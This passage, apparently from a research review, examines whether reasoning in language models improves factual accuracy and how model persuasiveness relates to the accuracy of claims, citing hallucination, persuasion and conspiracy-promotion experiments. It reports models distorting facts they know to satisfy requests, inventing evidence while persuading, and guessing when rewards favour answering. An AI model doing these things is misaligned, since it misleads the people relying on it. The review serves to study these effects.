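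This is odd given the padding experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which meaningless text made a small model more likely to accept a wrong answer. Extra tokens seem to affect a model's answers in more than one way, and whether they improve the answers depends on what else is in the model's context.

The content of the reasoning matters too, especially for pass@k. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The researchers then took the facts from the chain of thought, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off. It answered correctly again, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

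A model that recalls related facts as it reasons can also recall false ones, which can lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in every chain of thought. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the chains with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which would account for part of the gap. The gap shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. But they didn't insert the false facts, so they haven't shown that they caused the wrong answers.

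Some of the false facts are ones that the model would get right if asked directly. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes this as a common type of error in reasoning models, in which something earlier in the reasoning leads the model to misstate a fact it knows.

### The 2025 dispute over hallucination

In 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1 did better than its predecessor on SimpleQA, but OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than the earlier o1. Two groups of researchers then compared reasoning models with ordinary ones and also reached different conclusions.

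Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, tested six pairs of models, each with an ordinary model and a reasoning model built on it or on a closely related model. They used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, a similar Chinese test called HalluQA, and HaluEval, where the model has to pick the correct one of two answers. The reasoning model did worse in all six pairs. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct answers for both models in three of these pairs, and for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which Li and Ng tested separately.

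| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

The largest drops are hard to trust. A model that picked at random between HaluEval's two answers would score about 50%, so a score of 11.6% can't come from ignorance alone. Perhaps many replies never reached a clear answer, or gave it in a form that the scoring didn't recognise. Four of the six reasoning models were also distillations, smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's written reasoning without reinforcement learning. And o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests.

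*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts twelve reasoning models by training method. Some had supervised training on examples of good reasoning followed by reinforcement learning, while others had only one of the two. The paper compares each model with an ordinary counterpart on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a larger and easier collection of trivia questions.

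| Training | Pairs | Change on SimpleQA (points) | Change on TriviaQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Supervised only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

All four models with both kinds of training improved on both tests. Most of the others got worse. The worst result was for a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning only, whose TriviaQA score fell from 45.4% to 15.5%.

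DeepSeek-V3 and R1 appear in both studies. R1 did better than V3 on SimpleQA and TriviaQA but worse on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and HalluQA, so differences in training can't fully explain why the studies disagree. The tests measure different things, and a model can get better at recalling a name or a date while becoming more likely to repeat a popular misconception.

Neither group trained the models, so the developers' data, rewards and amounts of training varied along with the method. Yao and colleagues say a stricter comparison would have to control these. They varied reasoning itself in only one pair, by running Qwen3-32B with its thinking on and off. Thinking added 0.9 points on SimpleQA and 4.0 on TriviaQA, which fits the later result from Gekhman and colleagues.

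By the autumn of 2026 nobody had settled the matter with a cleaner experiment. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, went through 58 sources looking for a case in which one specific change made a model better at reasoning and less reliable on facts, with other conditions matched. With $\Delta R$ for the change in reasoning ability, $\Delta F$ for the change in factual reliability, and $\delta_R$ and $\delta_F$ for the smallest differences worth caring about, they required

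$$\Delta R > \delta_R \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta F < -\delta_F$$

None of the 58 sources established this, even after the researchers relaxed their requirements for thresholds and statistical reporting. They point out that this result doesn't rule out the trade-off.

### Proposed explanations

Li and Ng blame rewards that depend only on the final answer, and give three reasons.

Their first is noise. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of answering correctly, and gets a reward of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Most attempts then teach it nothing, and an occasional success changes it a lot. In their simplified analysis, the ratio of noise to useful signal in a single update is

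$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

At $p = 0.25$ this is about 1.7, and at $p = 0.01$ it is about 10. Second, a model has to keep trying unlikely answers to find the ones that earn a reward, and this randomness makes false statements more likely. Finally, a model can get stuck on a wrong answer. If all 16 of R1-Zero's attempts at a question gave the same wrong answer, every reward would be 0 and so would every difference from the average, so the model would learn nothing from those attempts.

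Noise and getting stuck explain why training might fail to correct a mistake, but not why a model that used to answer correctly would start answering wrongly, which is what the before-and-after figures show. Reinforcement learning also can't directly explain the results for the four distilled models, because they were never trained with it.

Yao and colleagues examined the wrong answers and found two patterns that were absent from the ordinary models they checked. In "flaw repetition", the model repeats the same faulty idea, sometimes until it runs out of space. In a "think–answer mismatch", the model reaches one answer in its chain of thought and then gives another. On SimpleQA, a model with only reinforcement learning showed repetition in 17.8% of its wrong answers and a mismatch in 4.6%. For a model with both kinds of training, the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%.

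These habits differ between training methods, but they account for a minority of the errors. A model that loops until it runs out of space loses accuracy without stating anything false, so it would be misleading to call this hallucination.

The same study measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers asked each question ten times and used the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. When a well-calibrated model gives the same answer nine times out of ten, that answer is right about 90% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.146 to 0.120 in a model with both kinds of training, and rose from about 0.11 to 0.183 in one with supervised training only. A poorly calibrated model is more likely to repeat the same wrong answer, in which case asking again won't reveal the error.

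### Rewarding true steps

If the trouble is that nobody checks the steps in between, an obvious remedy is to check them. Li and Ng's method, which they call FSPO, splits the chain of thought into sentences and has a separate model compare each one with relevant Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores $f_j = 1$ if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The reward for an attempt with $N$ sentences is

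$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose an attempt reaches the right answer in four sentences, of which the passages support three and contradict one. Its reward is $1 + (3-1)/4 = 1.5$.

The method then treats each sentence separately. If an attempt scored above average, ordinary training would make every word in it more likely, including those in any false sentences. FSPO reverses the training signal for false sentences, so the model becomes less likely to write them. It also makes true sentences more likely when they appear in attempts that scored below average.

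Li and Ng trained small models this way on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500, from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval. It also did better on MATH-500 and HaluEval than a version trained on the same questions with rewards for the final answer alone. Both versions started from the same model and used the same data, so comparing them gives better evidence about rewards than comparing different companies' models. The results also show that training can improve reasoning and factual accuracy together, at least in small models.

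The method needs something to check each sentence against, which is easy to find for trivia but hard to find for a new or disputed subject. Mathematics scores were also lower after training with 8,000 factual questions than with 2,000. For long answers, other researchers have used rewards that balance precision against detail and relevance, according to *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026). Without a reward for detail, a model could get a perfect score for precision by saying very little.

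### Knowing when to decline

Rewarding a model only for correct answers encourages guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Yu and colleagues find reasonable support for the idea that such rewards favour answering over declining, and cite studies in which reasoning models were less likely to decline unanswerable questions. They still want an experiment that trains copies of one model and varies only the reward.

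Reasoning can also produce errors that are harder to spot. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash by having them recommend computer science articles that met strict conditions, without looking anything up. Reasoning reduced the share of recommendations that broke the conditions from 66–75% to 13–26%. But the models' facts about the articles were mostly right without reasoning, whereas with it they altered facts they knew to make articles fit and invented more articles. A model might, for instance, change a real article's publication year to one the request allowed. Sometimes an honest reply would have been that the model knew of no suitable article. This result comes close to the trade-off that Yu and colleagues were looking for, although meeting a list of conditions is a narrow measure of reasoning ability.

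The AA-Omniscience benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses an index that adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives 0 when the model declines (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Answering with a probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, which is better than declining only if $p$ is above one half. The benchmark also reports accuracy, the share of all questions that the model gets right, and a hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly.

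In late 2026 the leader was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis had tested at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Index |
|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 |
| Maximum | 79% | 67 |

Raising reasoning effort from high to maximum improved accuracy by only two points. Based on rounded figures, the model answered about 13% of questions wrongly and declined 10% at high effort, compared with 12% and 9% at maximum. At both levels, it gave wrong answers to a little more than half of the questions it didn't get right and declined the rest. So extra effort helped it recall slightly more but didn't make it noticeably more likely to decline when it didn't know the answer.

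Other models show equally small differences. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1, the previous version, went from 66% accuracy at extra high effort to 67% at maximum, and the index for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 44 at high effort to 43 at extra high. In Artificial Analysis's spring 2026 results, GPT-5.5 scored 56% with high effort and 57% with extra high. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also concludes that more reasoning when answering doesn't reliably improve factual accuracy.

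All of these settings involve a lot of reasoning, so we can't use the differences between them to measure how much more accurate a model is with reasoning than without it. The first part of the reasoning may help much more than the last, as it did with the repeated phrase in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. The differences between models are far larger than those between settings. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 was 12 points more accurate than Fable 5.1. Reasoning training may have contributed to that gap, along with size, data and everything else that Anthropic changed.

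A model can have a low hallucination rate without answering many questions correctly. In the ranking that included GPT-6 Astra, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model without reasoning, had the lowest rate, 1%. Given how the rate is defined, it must have declined nearly every question that it didn't get right. Evans and colleagues' silent system, which is truthful because it never says anything, would have an even lower rate.

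Developers' safety reports also describe progress in what models know and in how well they hold back answers when unsure. Anthropic reports that hallucination "markedly improved" from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking on, had scored about 28% on the same questions. On a multilingual test of obscure facts, Mythos Preview replied "Unsure" to 55.2% of questions and gave a wrong answer to 12.1%. These comparisons between models don't isolate the effect of reasoning. The tests also use neutral questions, and a model may be less accurate when it is trying to persuade someone.

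### Judging other people's statements

A model may also have to decide whether to believe someone else. People tend to assume that others are telling the truth, which psychologists call truth bias. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) tested eight models for this bias with 200 hotel reviews, half honest and half written to deceive. Each model judged every review under three prompts, for a total of 4,800 judgments.

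The reasoning models called 59.3% of the reviews truthful on average, compared with 71.0% for ordinary models from the same companies. Barkett and colleagues report that even 59.3% is above the usual rates for people, although they tested no people themselves. The reasoning models were also right more often, in about 63% of cases compared with 56%, averaged over the three prompts and three companies.

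| Company | Ordinary model: reviews judged truthful | Reasoning model: reviews judged truthful |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 90.8% | o3: 54.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 66.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 44.8% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 55.3% | R1: 78.7% |

R1 was much more trusting than V3, the opposite of the average result. The average also excludes a fourth reasoning model, o4-mini, which recognised only 7% of the deceptive reviews with the neutral prompt and 32% when the prompt said that half of the reviews were deceptive. The paired models differ in more than reasoning. For example, Anthropic's Haiku models are smaller than its Sonnet models. Barkett and colleagues therefore describe a correlation and don't claim that reasoning caused the difference.

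Being less trusting doesn't always make a model more accurate. Half of the reviews were honest, so a perfect judge would call 50% of them truthful. When the prompt included a warning that the text might be deceptive, o3 called 49.5% truthful and was right 74.5% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became too suspicious, calling only 29.0% truthful, and was right 59.5% of the time, hardly better than Haiku's 58.5%.

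Hotel reviews are also an unusual test because they describe personal experiences that a model can't check. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that models relied heavily on whether a text was factually plausible, and that their truth bias varied between collections of texts. Factual plausibility is little help in judging a guest's account of a stay. A model that classifies a fake hotel review as genuine might still reject the false claim that Mercury is the hottest planet.

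## Comparing the gain in persuasion with the gain in accuracy

Persuasive effect is how far people's ratings move on a scale, while accuracy is the share of claims that are correct. To say which grows faster, we have to put both gains on a common scale, and the choice of that scale can reverse the answer.

### One new model, several answers

Suppose a developer releases a new version of a model. The old version shifts listeners' opinions by 10 points and gets 80% of its claims right. The new version shifts them by 12 points and gets 90% right.

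The most obvious scale is relative gain, which is the change divided by the starting value:

$$\text{relative gain} = \frac{x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}}}{x_{\text{old}}}$$

Persuasive effect rises by 2/10, or 20%, and accuracy by 10/80, or 12.5%, so by this measure persuasion has grown faster. But the share of wrong claims has halved, from 20% to 10%, which sounds like a much bigger improvement than the 20% gain in persuasion.

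Relative gain works well for persuasive effect, where zero means that listeners' views didn't change, but less well for accuracy, which can't exceed 100%. A model that starts at 80% accuracy can gain at most 25% in relative terms, so any increase of more than 25% in its persuasive effect will be larger than its gain in accuracy.

Persuasion has a ceiling too, since a listener who starts at 70 can move only 30 points towards full agreement. In the contest with expert persuaders, AI's lead over people was 8.7 points for listeners at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the second group's smaller room for change may be part of the reason. We can allow for both ceilings by asking how much of the remaining room the new version has used:

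$$\text{share of room used} = \frac{x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}}}{x_{\text{max}} - x_{\text{old}}}$$

If listeners start at 60 and the old version moves them to 70 and the new one to 72, the new version gains 2 of the 30 points that remained, or 7%. Accuracy gains 10 of its remaining 20 points, or 50%, which now puts it far ahead. This scale is useful when a model is already close to a limit. But using it assumes that bringing every listener to complete agreement is as achievable as getting every claim right, so persuasion will usually look slow.

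Another option is to divide each gain by the standard deviation across existing models, which shows how large the gain is compared with the usual differences between them. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports both measurements for the 13 models in its first experiment. The standard deviations are 2.6 points for persuasive effect and 13 points for accuracy, so both gains in the example equal 0.77 standard deviations. Across the four commercial models in the third experiment, the standard deviations are 1.4 and 8.4 points, which makes the gain in persuasion slightly larger, at 1.4 standard deviations compared with 1.2 for accuracy. This scale is good for comparing a new model with existing ones, but the answer depends on which models we include.

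All of these scales ignore how much a model says. The longer of the two invented messages about Mercury was the more accurate, yet each contained exactly one false claim. With $n$ claims in a conversation and a share $a$ of them accurate, the number of false claims is

$$F = n\,(1-a)$$

If the old version makes 10 claims, 2 are false. The new version also makes 2 false claims if it makes 20 in total, and 3 if it makes 30. The number of false claims is the best measure of how much misinformation a listener hears, but it doesn't measure persuasion, so it has to be considered alongside the persuasive effect. A wrong date also counts the same as a dangerous lie.

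Measurement error can change the answer as well. If each persuasive effect has a standard error of 0.6 points, the gain of 2 points could plausibly be anything from 0.3 to 3.7. The relative gain would then be somewhere between 3% and 37%, which is too wide a range to compare with 12.5%. A larger sample would narrow it. But a larger sample doesn't help with accuracy if the fact-checker makes systematic mistakes. If the checker misjudges a share $e$ of both true and false claims, the measured accuracy is

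$$a_{\text{measured}} = (1-e)\,a + e\,(1-a)$$

A checker that misjudges one claim in ten would rate the old version 74% accurate and the new one 82%. The share of wrong claims would seem to fall by less than a third, from 26% to 18%, when it had really halved.

### A study that measured both

*The levers of political persuasion* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*) reports experiments run from December 2024 to May 2025, in which 19 models argued for 707 political positions. The paper gives a total of 76,977 participants, but this counts some people more than once. There were 42,357 different people, all UK adults. Their conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers measured persuasive effect against a control group.

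GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of the claims did.

To test the procedure, the researchers had two professional fact-checkers go through 198 messages. The average of their judgments correlated at 0.87 with the automated claim counts and 0.84 with the automated accuracy scores. However, all the messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the more accurate models in the study, so the test doesn't show how well the procedure works on models that make more claims or more obscure claims.

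The persuasion results were more repeatable than the accuracy results. The August 2024 GPT-4o moved listeners by 8.4 to 8.6 points in all three experiments, while its share of accurate claims was 85%, 80% and 89%. For GPT-4.5, the share was 70% in the second experiment and 81% in the third, even though both used the same list of issues. It is safer to compare accuracy within an experiment than between experiments.

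### Larger models

Larger models did better on both measures. The researchers trained a group of open models for conversation in the same way, so the models differed mainly in size and in the amount of computation used to train them. For each tenfold increase in computation, persuasive effect grew by 1.8 points and the share of accurate claims by 5.0 points. Across all 13 models in the first experiment, persuasive effect and accuracy had a correlation of 0.93, calculated from the published averages.

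Whether persuasion or accuracy grew faster depends on how the gains are measured, as in the invented example. In the actual experiment, the small Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, moved listeners by 5.2 points. The largest Llama model, which took about 50 times as much computation to train, moved them by 8.7 points. Accuracy rose from 69% to 74%. In relative terms, persuasion grew by 66% and accuracy by only 7%. But accuracy gained 15% of the room it had left to improve, compared with about 9% for persuasion.

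Among commercial models, size was a poor predictor of both persuasiveness and accuracy. Developers had post-trained these models differently, mostly using secret methods, and the researchers found no reliable link between computation and persuasive effect. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 was no more accurate than the small Llama model and 13 points less accurate than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier.

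### Prompts that ask for facts

We don't need a common scale to compare the effects of prompting, because the most persuasive prompt made the models less accurate. In each conversation, the researchers gave the model one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible, while others were to tell stories, for example, or to appeal to the listener's moral values. The most persuasive was the information prompt, which asked for plenty of facts and evidence. Its average effect was 10.6 points, 27% larger than the basic prompt's 8.3. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the listener's own views before arguing were both less persuasive than the basic prompt.

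The table shows how the information prompt affected the four commercial models in the third experiment. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were inaccurate, so it is approximate. "False" means the checker scored the claim 50 or less.

| Model and prompt | Persuasive effect (points) | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | False claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
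| GPT-4o (August 2024), other prompts | 8.5 | 2.9 | 90% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), information | 10.4 | 10.9 | 84% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.5, other prompts | 10.5 | 8.3 | 82% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.5, information | 15.5 | 22.3 | 72% | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025), other prompts | 11.8 | 9.4 | 78% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025), information | 15.4 | 27.8 | 62% | 10.5 |
| Grok-3, other prompts | 9.0 | 13.0 | 73% | 3.5 |
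| Grok-3, information | 11.8 | 35.3 | 45% | 19.4 |

For every model, the information prompt increased persuasion and the number of claims, and reduced accuracy. The pattern was much less consistent between models. Grok-3 with the information prompt made about 19 false claims per conversation and moved listeners by 11.8 points. The March 2025 GPT-4o, with other prompts, moved listeners by the same amount while making only 2 false claims per conversation.

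Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with an average gain of 0.30 points in persuasive effect. But in the third experiment, one prompt told the model to show that other people agreed with the position. This prompt produced about 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as the basic prompt, yet was 0.9 points less persuasive.

### Post-training

The two versions of GPT-4o in the table are about the same size, as far as outsiders can tell, but differ in their post-training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with 100 times as much computation as the leading models of the time used would make it only 3.2 points more persuasive.

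The researchers also trained models to persuade, in two ways. In the first, a separate model predicted how much each of at least 12 draft replies would change the listener's mind, and the system sent the highest-scoring one. This raised the small Llama model's persuasive effect by 51%, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Averaged over the small and large Llama models, selecting replies this way raised persuasion by 2.3 points, added 1.2 claims per conversation, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

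The second method trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. It raised accuracy by 4.9 points and had no significant effect on persuasion.

These results fit a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, though not a strict one. When the researchers applied the selection method to the commercial models in the third experiment, persuasive effect rose by 0.8 points with no detectable loss of accuracy (−0.3 points, p = 0.44).

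### False claims in the most persuasive set-ups

To estimate what someone could achieve by combining every method, Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to predict which combinations of model, prompt, training and personal information about the listener would persuade best. In the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, the measured effect averaged 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all set-ups. Among listeners who initially disagreed, it averaged 26.1 points, compared with 15.2.

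The models made 22.5 claims per conversation in the most persuasive set-ups, and 30.0% were inaccurate. The averages for all set-ups were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The number of false claims per conversation is therefore roughly

$$5.6 \times 0.160 \approx 0.9 \quad\text{on average, and}\quad 22.5 \times 0.300 \approx 6.8 \quad\text{in the most persuasive set-ups.}$$

Persuasive effect rose by 69%, while the number of false claims rose more than sevenfold. The change seems much milder if measured only by the share of accurate claims, which fell from 84% to 70%. The conversations were more misleading but also more informative, since the listener heard about 16 accurate claims instead of 5.

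### Why accuracy fell

Hackenburg and colleagues think the models' inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of whatever makes them persuasive than a sign that false claims persuade better than true ones. To test this, they told the large Llama model to use made-up information. Its share of accurate claims was 2.5 points lower than with the ordinary information prompt, and it was slightly less persuasive, though that difference could be chance (−0.7 points, p = 0.16). The test is weak because the instruction to fabricate hardly changed how much the model fabricated.

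The other evidence comes from comparing all the set-ups. Among set-ups with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were never significantly more persuasive, and in two of the four sets of conversations they were significantly less so. In the third experiment, each claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 points in persuasion, but the gain was 0.30 points smaller if the claim was inaccurate, which, taken literally, means that inaccurate claims added almost nothing.

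The later contest with expert persuaders instead suggests that inaccurate claims also contributed to persuasion, because the number of accurate claims accounted for less of the variation in persuasive effect (75%) than the total number of claims did (89%). Neither study assigned true and false claims at random, so it remains unclear whether inaccurate claims add to persuasion. In both studies, however, a persuader could succeed without making mostly false claims. Some models in the contest were more accurate than their human competitors, while others were far less accurate.

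One possible explanation for the drop in accuracy is that a model uses its best-supported facts first, and when pressed for more it has to fall back on weaker ones. The table allows a rough check. For each model, we can work out how accurate the additional claims under the information prompt must have been to bring the overall share down as far as it fell:

$$a_{\text{added}} = \frac{n_{\text{info}}\,a_{\text{info}} - n_{\text{other}}\,a_{\text{other}}}{n_{\text{info}} - n_{\text{other}}}$$

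The August 2024 GPT-4o added 8 claims, about 82% of them accurate. GPT-4.5 added 14, with 66% accurate. The March 2025 GPT-4o added 18, with 54% accurate, and Grok-3 added 22, with only 28% accurate. The more claims a model added, the less accurate they were, as we'd expect if the models were running out of accurate claims to make. But these are only four models, and they differ in many other ways. The prompt may also have changed the kind of claim a model made, for example by encouraging precise statistics, which are easier to get wrong.

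### What this implies for reasoning

*The levers of political persuasion* varied model size, prompts, post-training and personal information, but not reasoning. Models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 answer without first writing a long chain of thought. To apply the results to reasoning, we'd have to assume that reasoning leads a model to make more claims, that the extra claims persuade people, and that they are less accurate than the rest.

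Chen and colleagues' doubts about information apply here too. In their first experiment, the information prompt had no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. It moved 19.6% of people on immigration, compared with 21.0% for the plain instruction, and 13.9% on the minimum wage, compared with 13.3%. For GPT-4.1, the effect across both issues fell from 17.1% to 12.7%.

The result may also depend on what counts as persuasion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could change people's attitudes and their behaviour, such as signing a real petition or donating money. Supplying information changed attitudes, but the study found no evidence that it changed behaviour, and the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. A campaign that wants signatures might therefore gain nothing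 from a model that makes more claims, though its listeners would still hear more false ones.

Reasoning could also weaken the trade-off by letting a model check a claim before making it. If reasoning halved the error rate in the most persuasive set-ups, from 30% to 15%, a model could make 45 claims per conversation instead of 22.5 without increasing the number of false ones. If it only helped the model produce more claims, the number of false claims would rise with the total.

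We found no experiment that varies reasoning and measures both persuasion and the accuracy of the persuader's claims. The contest with expert persuaders measured both but didn't vary reasoning. Zhao and colleagues did vary it, but they measured only persuasion. Besides the quiz questions, they used 1,000 claims on matters of opinion, which have no right answer to check the persuader's position against.

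*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) comes closer to measuring the gain in accuracy. It tested models on questions that took a true or false claim for granted. Models with reasoning were 2–11% more accurate on average than their counterparts without it. They also gave fewer neutral answers, which made them less accurate on partly true claims. When they agreed with a claim, they recalled evidence for it in their reasoning traces and built on it, whether the claim was true or false. When the questions strongly presupposed the claims, the models with reasoning still failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of the false ones.

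## Testing whether models argue as well for false claims as for true ones

Counting a model's false claims shows how often it misinforms people while arguing, but not whether false conclusions are harder to argue for than true ones. To test this, experimenters choose questions with known answers, randomly assign the model to argue the true or the false side, and compare the two persuasive effects to get the truth advantage. The side is assigned at random because a model that chose its own would mostly argue for the answer it rates as true, and the few topics on which it argued for something false would probably be unusual.

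Let $E_T$ be the model's effect when it argues for the truth and $E_F$ its effect when it argues for a falsehood. If it argues for the truth in a share $q$ of its conversations, listeners move towards the truth by an average of

$$G = q\,E_T - (1-q)\,E_F$$

If reasoning adds the same amount $d$ to both effects, the truth advantage stays the same, but $G$ changes by $(2q-1)\,d$. Whether listeners end up better informed then depends on what people use the model for. With $d = 5$, a model that argues for the truth 90% of the time leaves listeners 4 points closer to the truth than before, and one that does so 20% of the time leaves them 3 points further away. If reasoning adds more to $E_T$ than to $E_F$, listeners end up closer to the truth than before even when the model argues for each side equally often.

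### Conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran this test in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Only people who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100 took part, so that their belief could rise or fall. A model then argued either for or against the theory, and was allowed to invent evidence in both cases. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing against the theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

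In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to remove almost all its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23), and the confidence interval rules out an average advantage for the truth of more than about 1 point.

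The model did change minds by a large amount more often when it argued for the truth. It moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against the theory, but only 7% when it argued for it. Costello and colleagues think that arguing for the theory convinced many people it might have some merit, while arguing against it convinced a smaller number to largely give it up. They noticed this pattern after the fact, but it appeared again in the fourth experiment.

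Of the claims the model made for the theories, 26.5% were false, compared with 11.8% of those it made against them. Participants still rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and said they had learned more from them. That may be partly because they had picked theories they half believed, so a model arguing against one was also contradicting them.

The experiments had no control group, which matters more here than in an ordinary persuasion study. If people's belief tended to drop by a point regardless of what the AI argued, that would add a point to the measured effect of arguing against a claim and take a point from the effect of arguing for it, making the truth advantage 2 points too high. However, earlier studies with the same set-up found almost no such drift.

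Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then read that the AI might have used false information. They talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment began at 49 on the theory that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, reached 99 after the first conversation, and ended at 10. So people hadn't become attached to their new beliefs, at least not within a few minutes. Outside an experiment, though, few people find out right away that they have been misled and which claims were false.

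The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, and gave much the same result. The 814 participants moved 11.9 points towards the theory or 12.9 points away from it.

### Newer models

In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues used four of the most capable models available in early 2026. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories. The other three did argue for them, and the table shows how much they shifted people's beliefs.

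| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

On average, these models raised belief by 20.1 points and lowered it by 20.3. They were 7 or 8 points more persuasive than the standard GPT-4o in both directions, and the truth advantage was still close to zero. We'd expect this pattern if whatever has improved in these models helps them argue for any conclusion.

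The experiment doesn't show whether reasoning explains the difference between the newer models and GPT-4o, because it used each provider's default settings and didn't vary reasoning. The newer models also wrote about twice as much as GPT-4o, roughly 2,580 words per conversation compared with 1,250, and talked with a different and younger group of people. Results also varied among the three models. Claude was 6 points more persuasive when it argued for the theory, and Gemini was 9 points more persuasive when it argued against it, so a study of just one of them could have found an advantage for either side.

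Models changed what participants said they would post publicly more when arguing against a false theory than when arguing for it. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a model had argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, averaged over all four models. Arguments for the theory raised that proportion by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, neither quite statistically significant, and had no detectable effect with Gemini. Perhaps people are more careful about a claim when their reputation is at stake. Nobody actually posted anything, so these results measure only stated intentions.

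### Quiz answers

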